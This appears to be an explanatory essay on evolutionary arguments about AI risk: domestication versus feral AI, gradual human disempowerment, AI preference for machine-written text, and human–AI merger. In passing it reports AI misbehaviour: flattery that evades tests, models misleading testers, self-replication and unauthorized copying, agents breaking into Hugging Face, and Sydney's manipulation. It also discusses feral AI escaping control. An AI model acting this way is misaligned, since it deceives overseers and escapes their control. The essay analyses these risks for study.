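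Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. Early critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. They reply that nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. The falling estimated frequency of reactor core damage indicates that standards have risen for decades. Some analysts even think regulation is now so strict that it holds the industry back.

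Both industries are heavily regulated, so the examples show what a regulated market can do. Their accidents are also hard to miss. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. If an AI system harms people who never bought it, or does its harm gradually, the market may not punish its maker.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that a reactor fails in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, whereas people might use AI to make biological weapons or concentrate power, and an AI system might seize computing power for itself. Regulators may not foresee every danger. Boudry and Friederich doubt that missing some dangers would breed selfish AI, because a general-purpose system has to meet many different requirements, all set by people with some foresight.

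The other difference is that engineers understand reactors far better than they understand the inner workings of large AI models. Boudry and Friederich compare this with breeding before modern genetics, when people worked largely by trial and error and some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They think that not understanding the mechanism makes accidents more likely but doesn't make selection blind. This holds when breeders can observe the trait that matters, as growers can when poisonous potatoes make people ill.

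### Redesign, and traits that designers cannot see

In the earlier example of 100 software agents, half had a trait that earned them three copies each instead of one. Selection alone raised the trait's share from 50% to 75% in a generation. If designers can see the trait and remove it from a third of its bearers' copies, redesign cancels that 25-point gain and the share stays at 50%.

More generally, let p be the trait's share and m the fraction of its bearers' copies from which designers remove it. The share in the next generation is

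p′ = 3p(1 − m) / (1 + 2p)

If designers remove the trait from a fraction m of the copies in every generation, its share settles at 1 − 1.5m, as long as m is below two thirds. The share settles at 25% if they remove the trait from half of the copies, and at 85% if they remove it from only a tenth. To eliminate the trait, they have to remove it from at least two thirds of the copies in every generation. Stronger selection makes this harder. If the trait led to ten copies instead of three, they would have to remove it from at least nine tenths.

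These figures apply if every case is equally easy to find. Suppose the trait is a habit of flattering users, which makes them use the system more. The habit is obvious in 45 of the 50 flatterers and too subtle for the company's tests to detect in the other five. Designers remove it from every copy in which they detect it, but the five subtle flatterers still leave three copies each.

| Generation | Obvious flatterers | Subtle flatterers | Others | Share that flatter |
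| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 185 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 45 | 185 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 135 | 185 | 42% |
| 4 | 0 | 405 | 185 | 69% |

After one generation, the company would seem to have almost solved the problem. By the fourth, flattery would be more common than at the start, and the tests would detect none of it. The company could still correct this with a better test or by returning to an older model that doesn't flatter, an option dog breeders rarely have. But designers would have to keep improving their tests for as long as flattery gave models an advantage.

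### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry used the domestication argument against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought they had overstated how close it was. They replied in July 2026. His letter condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that addresses their objections to the comparison with domestic animals.

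One objection is that AI has no central breeder. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy and modify it, so users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. The three think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way, through countless choices by thousands of farmers and dog owners. He adds that people bred dogs in many directions because their aims differed, and that a similar variety of aims would make a single selfish type of AI less likely. This is a good reply where the selectors want different things, but if they all want a system that holds people's attention, for example, thousands of independent choices will push the same way.

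The three also warn that platforms selecting for engagement, and attackers selecting for offensive ability, can later undo a company's efforts. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes such harm to the people doing the selecting. This matters in practice because governments can fine a company for the harm it causes, which they can't do with a virus.

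They also disagree about how close current research is to open-ended evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry answers that how many offspring an agent leaves depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose. He is right about the selection, but the variation comes from a language model, and people control it less closely.

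Boudry answers the worry that selection for intelligence will make AI harder to control by citing chess programs, which people have bred for playing strength for decades without losing control of them. But chess programs are a poor guide to how AI that understands its own situation would behave. They reason only about chess, and Boudry and Friederich themselves wrote that such programs lack "situational awareness", an understanding of what they are and how people trained them, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems that have it.

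In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that when society could collapse, people should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that precaution can itself do damage. For instance, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although by his account COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. The Rio wording partly meets this objection because it covers only cost-effective measures, but the stricter rule in the reply does not, since it gives a remote catastrophe the same weight as a likely one.

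Müller and colleagues also repeat that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Boudry accepts that this is a risk but observes that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes. His comparison overlooks that a fault testers miss in a model is present in every copy of it, whereas a breeder who misjudges one puppy has one dangerous dog.

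Finally, the reply cites reports that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies of themselves. It acknowledges that evolution did not produce these abilities, but suggests that they, or deception learned in training, could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

### Whether AI has anything to gain

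Boudry doubts that today's AI deceives anyone in the biological sense. A moth doesn't intend to deceive with its misleading wing markings, but the genes behind them spread because the markings fool other animals. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its spread doesn't depend on whether it fools people. Models learn from text by people who lie, so they produce lies where lies would fit, much as they profess love in the middle of a romance. He accepts that even the appearance of deception could be worrying.

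He may well be right about where this behaviour comes from, but its origin doesn't settle the question. In his moth example, the misleading markings first arose by chance, and selection preserved them because they worked. If models that mislead their testers are more likely to reach the market and become the basis of later models, misleading testers helps a lineage spread, even without any intent to deceive.

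The same reasoning weakens an argument in the earlier paper. Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI system would hide its selfishness from human selectors only if it was already selfish, so deception could not explain how selfishness evolved. But training might produce a little selfishness by accident, and selection would then only have to preserve it. Their stronger point is that deceit would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively. Boudry thinks companies do respond, by retraining their models, and he cites a claim that models are scoring better on tests of alignment, which measure how far they do what people want. That is some evidence for his view, though models that had only learned to pass the tests would also score well.

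In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what developers select. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on its tasks. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently, and the data and procedures that yield useful systems. None of this rewards a system for staying in existence. By contrast, every living thing descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, which is why self-preservation is so deeply ingrained.

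Drexler also points out that an organism that dies young passes nothing on, whereas a training procedure can use a poor intermediate version of a model to determine which way to adjust it. In the Price equation, such training belongs mainly to the transmission term, because it alters a model instead of choosing between models. Often there is no lasting individual to preserve, since a single AI service may use dozens of specialized models for one task and then shut them down.

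According to a well-known argument, advanced AI would try to survive even if it hadn't evolved to, because survival helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Drexler answers that the argument applies only to systems that act on lasting goals, and that most AI responds to tasks when someone sets them. Boudry makes a similar point and adds that a model will sit idle for ever if nobody prompts it. One reader of his essay objected that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so at a time, and will probably soon pursue coherent goals over long periods. That reader and another cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

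Drexler accepts that AI could acquire such drives, and he lists several ways it might, including imitation of human behaviour, long training by reward and economic pressure on the companies involved. He considers these dangers manageable because they arise from particular design choices. His case is therefore about what happens by default. Hendrycks could accept nearly all of it and still maintain that competition will drive developers away from the default. In a later version of the essay, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler recommends thinking of intelligence as a resource that people can shape and direct, which makes the choice of design the central question.

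In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) traces the difference between living things and language models to metabolism. Living things must continually rebuild themselves or die. Natural selection has turned this need into drives, and into inner mechanisms that stand in for selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects a poison that might otherwise have killed it. Language models produce things for people and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

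This explains why a chatbot might lack the drives of an animal. It is less reassuring about a program that had to earn money to pay for its server or stop running, since that program would depend on a constant supply of resources, much as an organism does. Heylighen also expects models to absorb human values from their training text, but Drexler observes that they also learn from it how people behave when they want power or fear death.

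### What both sides concede about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that reproduce without supervision and compete with one another for many generations. They would expect some of those systems to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Boudry has since gone further, and finds it plausible that some AI will one day go feral, by accident or because somebody releases it, and would be very hard to eradicate. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not claim that the dangerous kind of evolution has already begun.

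They still disagree about how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, he notes, and people would have tame AI to help them hunt the feral kind. He mentions in a footnote that our own ancestors were an exception, since they drove several species of large animal to extinction. This is the closest of his precedents to a contest between unequal intelligences. He answers that feral AI would face tame AI instead of large, dumb animals. That may be true, but it makes human safety depend on the tame systems staying tame and keeping up with the escaped ones.

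A reader of the essay added that escaped AI would start out with the traits people had bred into it, just as feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. How long those traits lasted would depend on what helped the programs spread, and software can go through many generations quickly.

An intelligent system that escaped might also direct its own evolution by choosing its successors' features. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect this process to be blinder than human breeding, and they doubt that superintelligent AI would leave its development to chance. They grant that some such scenarios could loosely count as AI outcompeting humans. In their account, AI stays tame because humans control it, so the machines' own foresight would not make up for the loss of that control.

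Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to recognize the approach of feral AI before it arrives. The risk assessment they propose would look for five properties:

- Copying: the system can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Heredity: prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Variation: the system can rewrite, retrain or combine these components.
- Selection: rewards, test scores, popularity or the evasion of controls affect which versions continue.
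- Access: the system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

They cite an agent called Continual Harness that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records, much like a breeder's pedigrees, and could not release agents able to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a signature that let its maker revoke it.

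Rana and Singh do not yet say how much heredity or variation would be too much. That matters because many useful agents keep memories, revise their own instructions and browse the web. Copying without human help is the easiest of the five to set a clear limit on, and Boudry would stop calling AI domesticated at that point.

Keeping AI tame would still leave a danger that Drexler considers at least as serious as rogue machines. Developers select systems for pleasing people, and what pleases people can harm them. Social media algorithms, for example, kept users engaged as they were selected to do, and he blames them for addiction and polarization. He fears that AI could become so good at giving people what they appear to want that it weakens their judgement and their ability to act for themselves.

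## The case that humans could be displaced without any AI trying to win

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever sought power. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand work and decisions to AI because it served them better, and their societies would slowly stop responding to human needs. They restated the argument later that year in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning.

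Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems have always needed people. An economy with starving workers produces little, and an army that hates its government may not defend it. The researchers suspect that this need has mattered more than deliberate control, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it.

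### The economy

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore supply most of the work and most of the demand. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a coffee. Growers, shippers and baristas provide it because they want to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because they have a job too. If AI did the work, people would lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their spending power as consumers at the same time.

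Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. AI might be able to do those other jobs too. A firm can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software.

Expectations about AI could speed up displacement. A student who thinks AI will soon do legal research has less reason to learn it, and a law firm has less reason to train juniors. The resulting shortage of trained people would make AI more necessary, even if the student and the firm had overestimated AI. How far wages would fall is a separate question, which depends partly on comparative advantage.

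Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms.

### Culture

Ideas, customs and beliefs also compete to spread. Some, such as a recipe or a good way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread at people's expense, as parasites do. This damage has been limited, because a belief that ruined a community usually disappeared with it.

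An ideology hostile to human beings has always needed reasonably healthy human followers to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it might no longer need them if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of a culture. A belief could then keep spreading while it ruined the people who held it.

Sydney is an early example of a pattern of behaviour passing from one company's AI to another's. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them.

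People may also choose AI culture gladly. AI can supply patience, affection and personal tutoring, which many people get too little of from each other. The more conversation passes through AI, the more people give up by avoiding it. People slowly learned to recognize spam and online radicalization, but new kinds of manipulation could appear faster than people learn to recognize them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome for humanity with the present position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them.

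### States

Governments have needed their citizens' work, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this need helped make states more responsive to them. The need for skilled workers gave governments a reason to build schools, and the need for motivated soldiers gave them a reason to extend political rights.

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, suggest what happens when a government needs its people less. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, any government might end up in this position. The precedent is not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, though Norway's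 government still needs Norwegians for nearly everything other than oil revenue.

Governments also depend on people for armed force. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. Civil servants can also restrain a government by applying harsh rules leniently. Elections could continue through these changes, even as politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

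### How a loss in one area weakens the remedy in another

People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people who used to fund the government would now live on its payments. The government could then mistreat them without endangering its revenue, and they would risk losing their income if they displeased it.

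Other remedies carry similar risks. If people asked the government to restrict harmful AI content, the government would gain power over what they read and hear. Holding more referendums to keep control of the government would mean deciding more policy by opinions that AI had helped to form. Money can also buy influence over politics and culture. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway legislators and the public, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation.

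In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes reviewing the argument, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why the three systems would not keep one another in good order, given that they start in fairly good order. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same incentive to replace people acts on all three at once. That incentive could outweigh the forces that oppose it, but they do not estimate the relative strength of the two.

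### Selection among institutions

This argument applies the logic of natural selection to firms, states and ideas. Firms differ in how much they leave to human judgement. They copy one another's methods, which provides a kind of heredity, and some methods make firms grow faster. States fit the pattern less well because, as Boudry and Friederich said of empires, they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Still, states imitate successful rivals, and weak ones sometimes lose territory or influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Anarchy as Architect* that a technology can lower human well-being if it makes less equal kinds of state more competitive.

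Two hypothetical firms each start with 100 units of business and use equally capable, equally obedient AI. At the first, a person approves every important decision, while the second lets its AI act without waiting for approval. Because approval takes time and money, the first firm grows by 5% a year and the second by 8%.

| Year | Firm with human approval | Firm without it | Share of business that people approve |
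| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 163 | 216 | 43% |
| 20 | 265 | 466 | 36% |
| 30 | 432 | 1,006 | 30% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 4,690 | 20% |

After fifty years, the first firm is more than eleven times its original size and has not dismissed its approvers. But people now approve only a fifth of the two firms' combined business, and this did not require either AI system to want to survive or expand.

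Stronger price competition could put the first firm out of business. Suppose both firms sell the same product for $100. Supplying it costs the second firm $93 and the first $97, because approval adds $4. If the second firm cuts its price to $95, it still earns $2 on each sale, while the first loses $2 if it matches that price. The first firm then has to drop its approvers, find customers who will pay extra for human judgement, or close.

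Approval can also save a firm more than it costs. If one order in 200 contains a mistake that would cost the firm $1,000, and the approver always catches it, approval saves an average of $5 per order and costs $4, so the firm with people has the advantage. If the AI improves until it makes such a mistake only once in 400 orders, approval saves $2.50 and again costs more than it saves. If a court then doubled the damages, the saving would return to $5. Selection between firms therefore removes human judgement only where it costs the firm more than the mistakes it prevents, and the cost of those mistakes depends partly on the law.

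*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with firms that have no people. Such a team might outperform people working without AI, even if its output reflected human values less well than theirs. The number of people in a company could then overstate human influence, because it would include people who accept nearly every suggestion the AI makes.

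### Why obedient AI does not solve the problem

Boudry's case for domestication rests on people choosing which AI systems to copy. The two firms in the example do choose, and they get the fast, cheap, reliable decisions they selected for. But no firm chose the result for society as a whole. Selecting systems more carefully wouldn't change that result, because the systems aren't faulty.

AI's obedience can be part of the problem. Soldiers restrain a government because they may disobey, and workers restrain an employer because they may walk out. AI that carried out every lawful order would provide neither restraint. People have so far relied partly on human reluctance to limit power, and to replace it they would have to build limits into AI or into the law.

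Whom an AI system obeys also matters. One reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online essay, objected that "corrigibility" would solve the problem. The term has several meanings, but a corrigible system is roughly one that helps people correct it. That would help if the people able to correct a system included those it was displacing, but a firm's AI could accept every correction from the firm's managers and none from the staff it replaced.

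Kulveit raised a similar question about governments in a reply beneath Davidson's notes. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves a particular president, the country moves towards personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. The AI could instead answer to a court or to several rival parties, but someone would need to design and defend each of these arrangements.

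### Whether owners, consumers and voters would stay in charge

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own the AI. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to these owners. They don't have to slow a company down to keep that income, because they can tell their AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still decide how to spend the profits. Competition could therefore remove people from the second firm's daily decisions while they still owned the firm.

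He also argues that people with money would still determine which culture sold, even if AI produced it. People exploited by harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He adds that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it.

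Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. He can imagine everyone losing power even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

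In his reply, Kulveit doubted that formal ownership would continue to give real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name. Its predecessors go back to around the thirteenth century, when the king had considerable say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Today the king has almost no say. Another reader answered that kings did not lose their power through subtle drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and his son James II was deposed. The history suggests that owners can become figureheads, but also that they notice and fight. In Britain, power also passed to other people, who already had the support of an army or an electorate.

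Property can lose its value as well as its protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who noted that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Dividends are also riskier than wages as a sole source of income. Another participant in the discussion said that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, while a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living.

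As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that a government could use taxes on AI to give everybody capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not require a new government payment every year, though they would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

Kulveit replied that culture helps to form buyers' preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture partly determines what buyers want. This weakens Davidson's argument but does not defeat it, because people have some strong preferences that do not come from culture, such as not wanting to die.

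Davidson argues persuasively that the owners of AI would be hard to dislodge as long as it obeyed them. But by his account only a small fraction of humanity would own much capital, so most people would not have this protection. Kulveit and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that most people could lose influence than that everyone could.

Something else has to go wrong to get from a few people to none. Davidson constructed such a scenario and found it more convincing than he expected. In it, AI diverts much of the wealth it creates to purposes of no value to people, though it does not seek power. Firms use it anyway because it gives them an edge over their rivals. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. People also adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing, such as the belief that AI deserves to take humanity's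 place. Davidson still considered changes this large unlikely.

### Whether people would resist

The sharpest criticism from social science is that the people in these scenarios hardly react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Neither specifies how people would interpret AI, organize against it or defend it, although such conflicts have accompanied many earlier technological changes.

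Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects larger conflicts as AI spreads, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced.

Predictions can also change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A forecast that humans will be disempowered could have the opposite effect by provoking people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react strongly enough to the expected arrival of advanced AI to redirect its development, which could happen before the technology arrives.

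This is a real gap in the original argument, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution mostly to explain how AI surveillance might suppress them. But Jedlička's examples are mixed evidence for his view. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, but a strike by people whose work AI already does would not stop any work. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when it may also seem least urgent.

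Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control of its companies. These differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely, but they also create variation for selection to act on. If countries that protected human roles grew more slowly, the outcome would depend on whether faster-growing countries could dominate them. They might not be able to, since a smaller economy can survive for a long time beside a larger one if it can defend itself and has something to trade.

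Despite his criticism, he writes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them.

### Whether people would notice and reverse course

Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason for optimism. People would have time to study the problem as it developed, and could use AI to help solve it. They would also have a strong incentive to act if everyone were losing.

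In the milder version, the early stages would look like success. Incomes, public services and medicine could improve while people's share of control fell, as it did in the table. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) adds that politicians attend to visible crises, so they might rescue an industry that collapsed but overlook a slow decline in people's economic role. The paper's proposal about the middle of the century is speculative, but it describes a familiar weakness of governments.

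People might also notice what was happening but find it too difficult to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a formal right to withdraw from the practical ability to do so. A hospital might be free to switch off the AI that schedules its operations, but doing so would harm patients if nobody on the staff still knew how to do the scheduling. The hospital could stay able to switch it off safely by retaining trained staff, maintaining a backup system and rehearsing the switch. All three cost money, so a competitor that skipped them would look more efficient until something went wrong.

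Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI would need international agreement, because a single firm or country that cut back its use of AI would put itself at a disadvantage. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden uses are, the harder people will try to evade the limits. They also want to measure the loss of human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

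### Evidence that AI prefers machine-written text

The argument predicts that once AI makes choices as well as products, it could favour things made for AI. Six researchers, including Kulveit, tested a small part of this. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and paired a human-written description of each with one from a language model. They then asked language models which product, paper or film they would recommend. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. With GPT-4 as the writer, the machine-written version won this often:

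| Item described | Chosen by language models | Chosen by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Comparing models with people helps test whether models chose GPT-4's descriptions because they were better written. People also preferred GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so quality could explain part of the models' preference there. Quality, as these people judged it, could not explain the models' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap between models and people was smaller for papers and disappeared for films, where models chose its text 56% of the time and people 57%.

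If the product figures held for real buyers who had to choose one of two advertisements, and AI assistants made a quarter of the purchases, the machine-written advertisement would win about 49% of the time. If assistants made 30% of the purchases, it would win about 52% of the time. Sellers would then do better to write for the assistants, even though most buyers would still be people, who preferred the human version.

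Laurito and colleagues call the possible cost to people a "gate tax", because anyone who wanted fair treatment might have to pay for a good model to write for them. More speculatively, if AI agents began trading on their own, the same preference could gradually displace human traders.

Models might prefer model-written text because they share a taste or because each favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested these explanations by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the study. The same five models had written the text and made the choices, so he could check whether each favoured its own text by more than that text's general appeal to all five would explain. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points. When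 he shuffled which chooser counted as the writer's own model, a difference at least that large appeared 14% of the time, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

The data would very probably have revealed a five-point advantage, but could not rule out a much smaller one. The shared preference was far larger, with every model choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. For human displacement, the shared preference is more worrying because it puts human writers at a disadvantage whichever model chooses.

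Job applications may be different. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models screening applicants may systematically prefer résumés that the same model generated. Applicants would then gain from guessing which model an employer used and writing their résumés with it, an advantage unavailable to people who wrote without AI.

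These experiments have serious limits. Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item, and describe the human results as preliminary. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Many of the models' choices depended on the order of the descriptions. In one set of trials that Żatuchin examined, a model picked whichever came first 92% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this bias mostly pulls the result towards 50% and makes any preference look weaker. None of the tests involved an assistant spending its owner's money. An owner who disliked the results could also change the instructions or the model.

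## The case that humans and AI would go on needing each other

Hendrycks's argument and gradual disempowerment both depend on AI no longer needing people. Some biologists think humans and AI could instead come to rely on each other so heavily that neither could manage alone. In nature, such relationships range from mutualism, in which two species benefit each other but live separately, as bees and flowering plants do, to complete merger.

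### How two microbes became one cell

The cells of every animal, plant and fungus descend from a merger of two ancient microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey recounts in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) how their association became permanent. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium lost most of its genes as it became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

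Biologists call this a major transition. In others, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. In each case Lewontin's conditions came to hold for the whole as well as for its parts. Beehives, for example, differ from one another, produce daughter hives, and resemble the hives they came from, so natural selection can act on hives.

A merger between unlike partners is hard to start because the partners reproduce separately. If a pair does well together but its descendants end up with other partners, the pair's success is not inherited. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions, which he calls a scaffold, can hold partners together until they evolve ways of staying together on their own.

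His example is an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, who grew two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and one green, in 60 small wells. A well with equal numbers of each looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 yellowest communities and started two new ones from each. After 35 rounds, yellow communities persisted. When they chose the 30 survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

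Selection on whole communities can therefore preserve a partnership that competition between its members would destroy, although in this case the experimenters held the partners together. Rainey expects continued selection to favour bacteria that keep the mixture stable without help, but he bases this on mathematical models, not on a result of the experiment.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

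Rainey suggests that law or custom could require everyone to carry a personal AI device, and require parents to copy what their devices had learned onto a device for each child. Children would then resemble their parents in both their human and their AI parts, without anyone having to put AI into human genes. The combinations of human and AI that raised the most children would spread. The devices would depend on people from the start. People could at first do without the devices, but Rainey expects selection to make people dependent on them too.

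Rainey distinguishes AI from hammers, which might also seem to qualify because they help people survive and people pass their designs on. Rainey's reason is that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so people and AI could adapt to each other far more quickly than people and hammers do.

Rainey returned to the idea with the ecologist Michael Hochberg. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single individual on which selection acts as a whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partner, career opportunities and access to education, and people rely on it for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would supply reproduction and energy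 while AI handled information.

These are signs of dependence, which is only part of what a major transition requires. People also depend on electricity, but families don't pass their own power grids down to their children. Natural selection can act on humans and AI together only if the two are inherited together.

In his 2026 paper, Rainey distinguishes three ways in which humans and AI might become more closely joined:

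- Long-lasting AI systems that do not reproduce could change which people do well. He thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. They could influence human evolution, but no combination of human and AI would leave offspring.
- AI systems could reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. The partners' interests might conflict, as they do in biological partnerships, so something would have to keep cheats in check.
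- Children could inherit AI from their parents, as in the proposal about personal devices.

Such inheritance exists only partly. Parents hand old phones to their children, often with apps and subscriptions still on them. But a child usually uses the same AI models as classmates from other families, and a company can change a model in millions of households at once.

Human reproduction would influence AI far more slowly than the decisions of AI companies would. In a hypothetical case, half of all families use an AI that gives good medical advice and raise an average of 2.2 children, while the other half use a different AI and raise 2. If every child inherits the family's AI, the better adviser's share of users rises from 50% to about 52% in one human generation. If children choose their AI without regard to their parents' choice, the difference in family size has no effect on either AI's share.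 In both cases, the company behind the other AI could give it the same medical knowledge in an update.

In 2023 Rainey called such a transition "imminently realizable". *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried his paper, describes this line of research as more speculative than the others in the issue. His 2026 paper is more cautious. It sets out how people could recognize a merger of humans and AI but does not predict one, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

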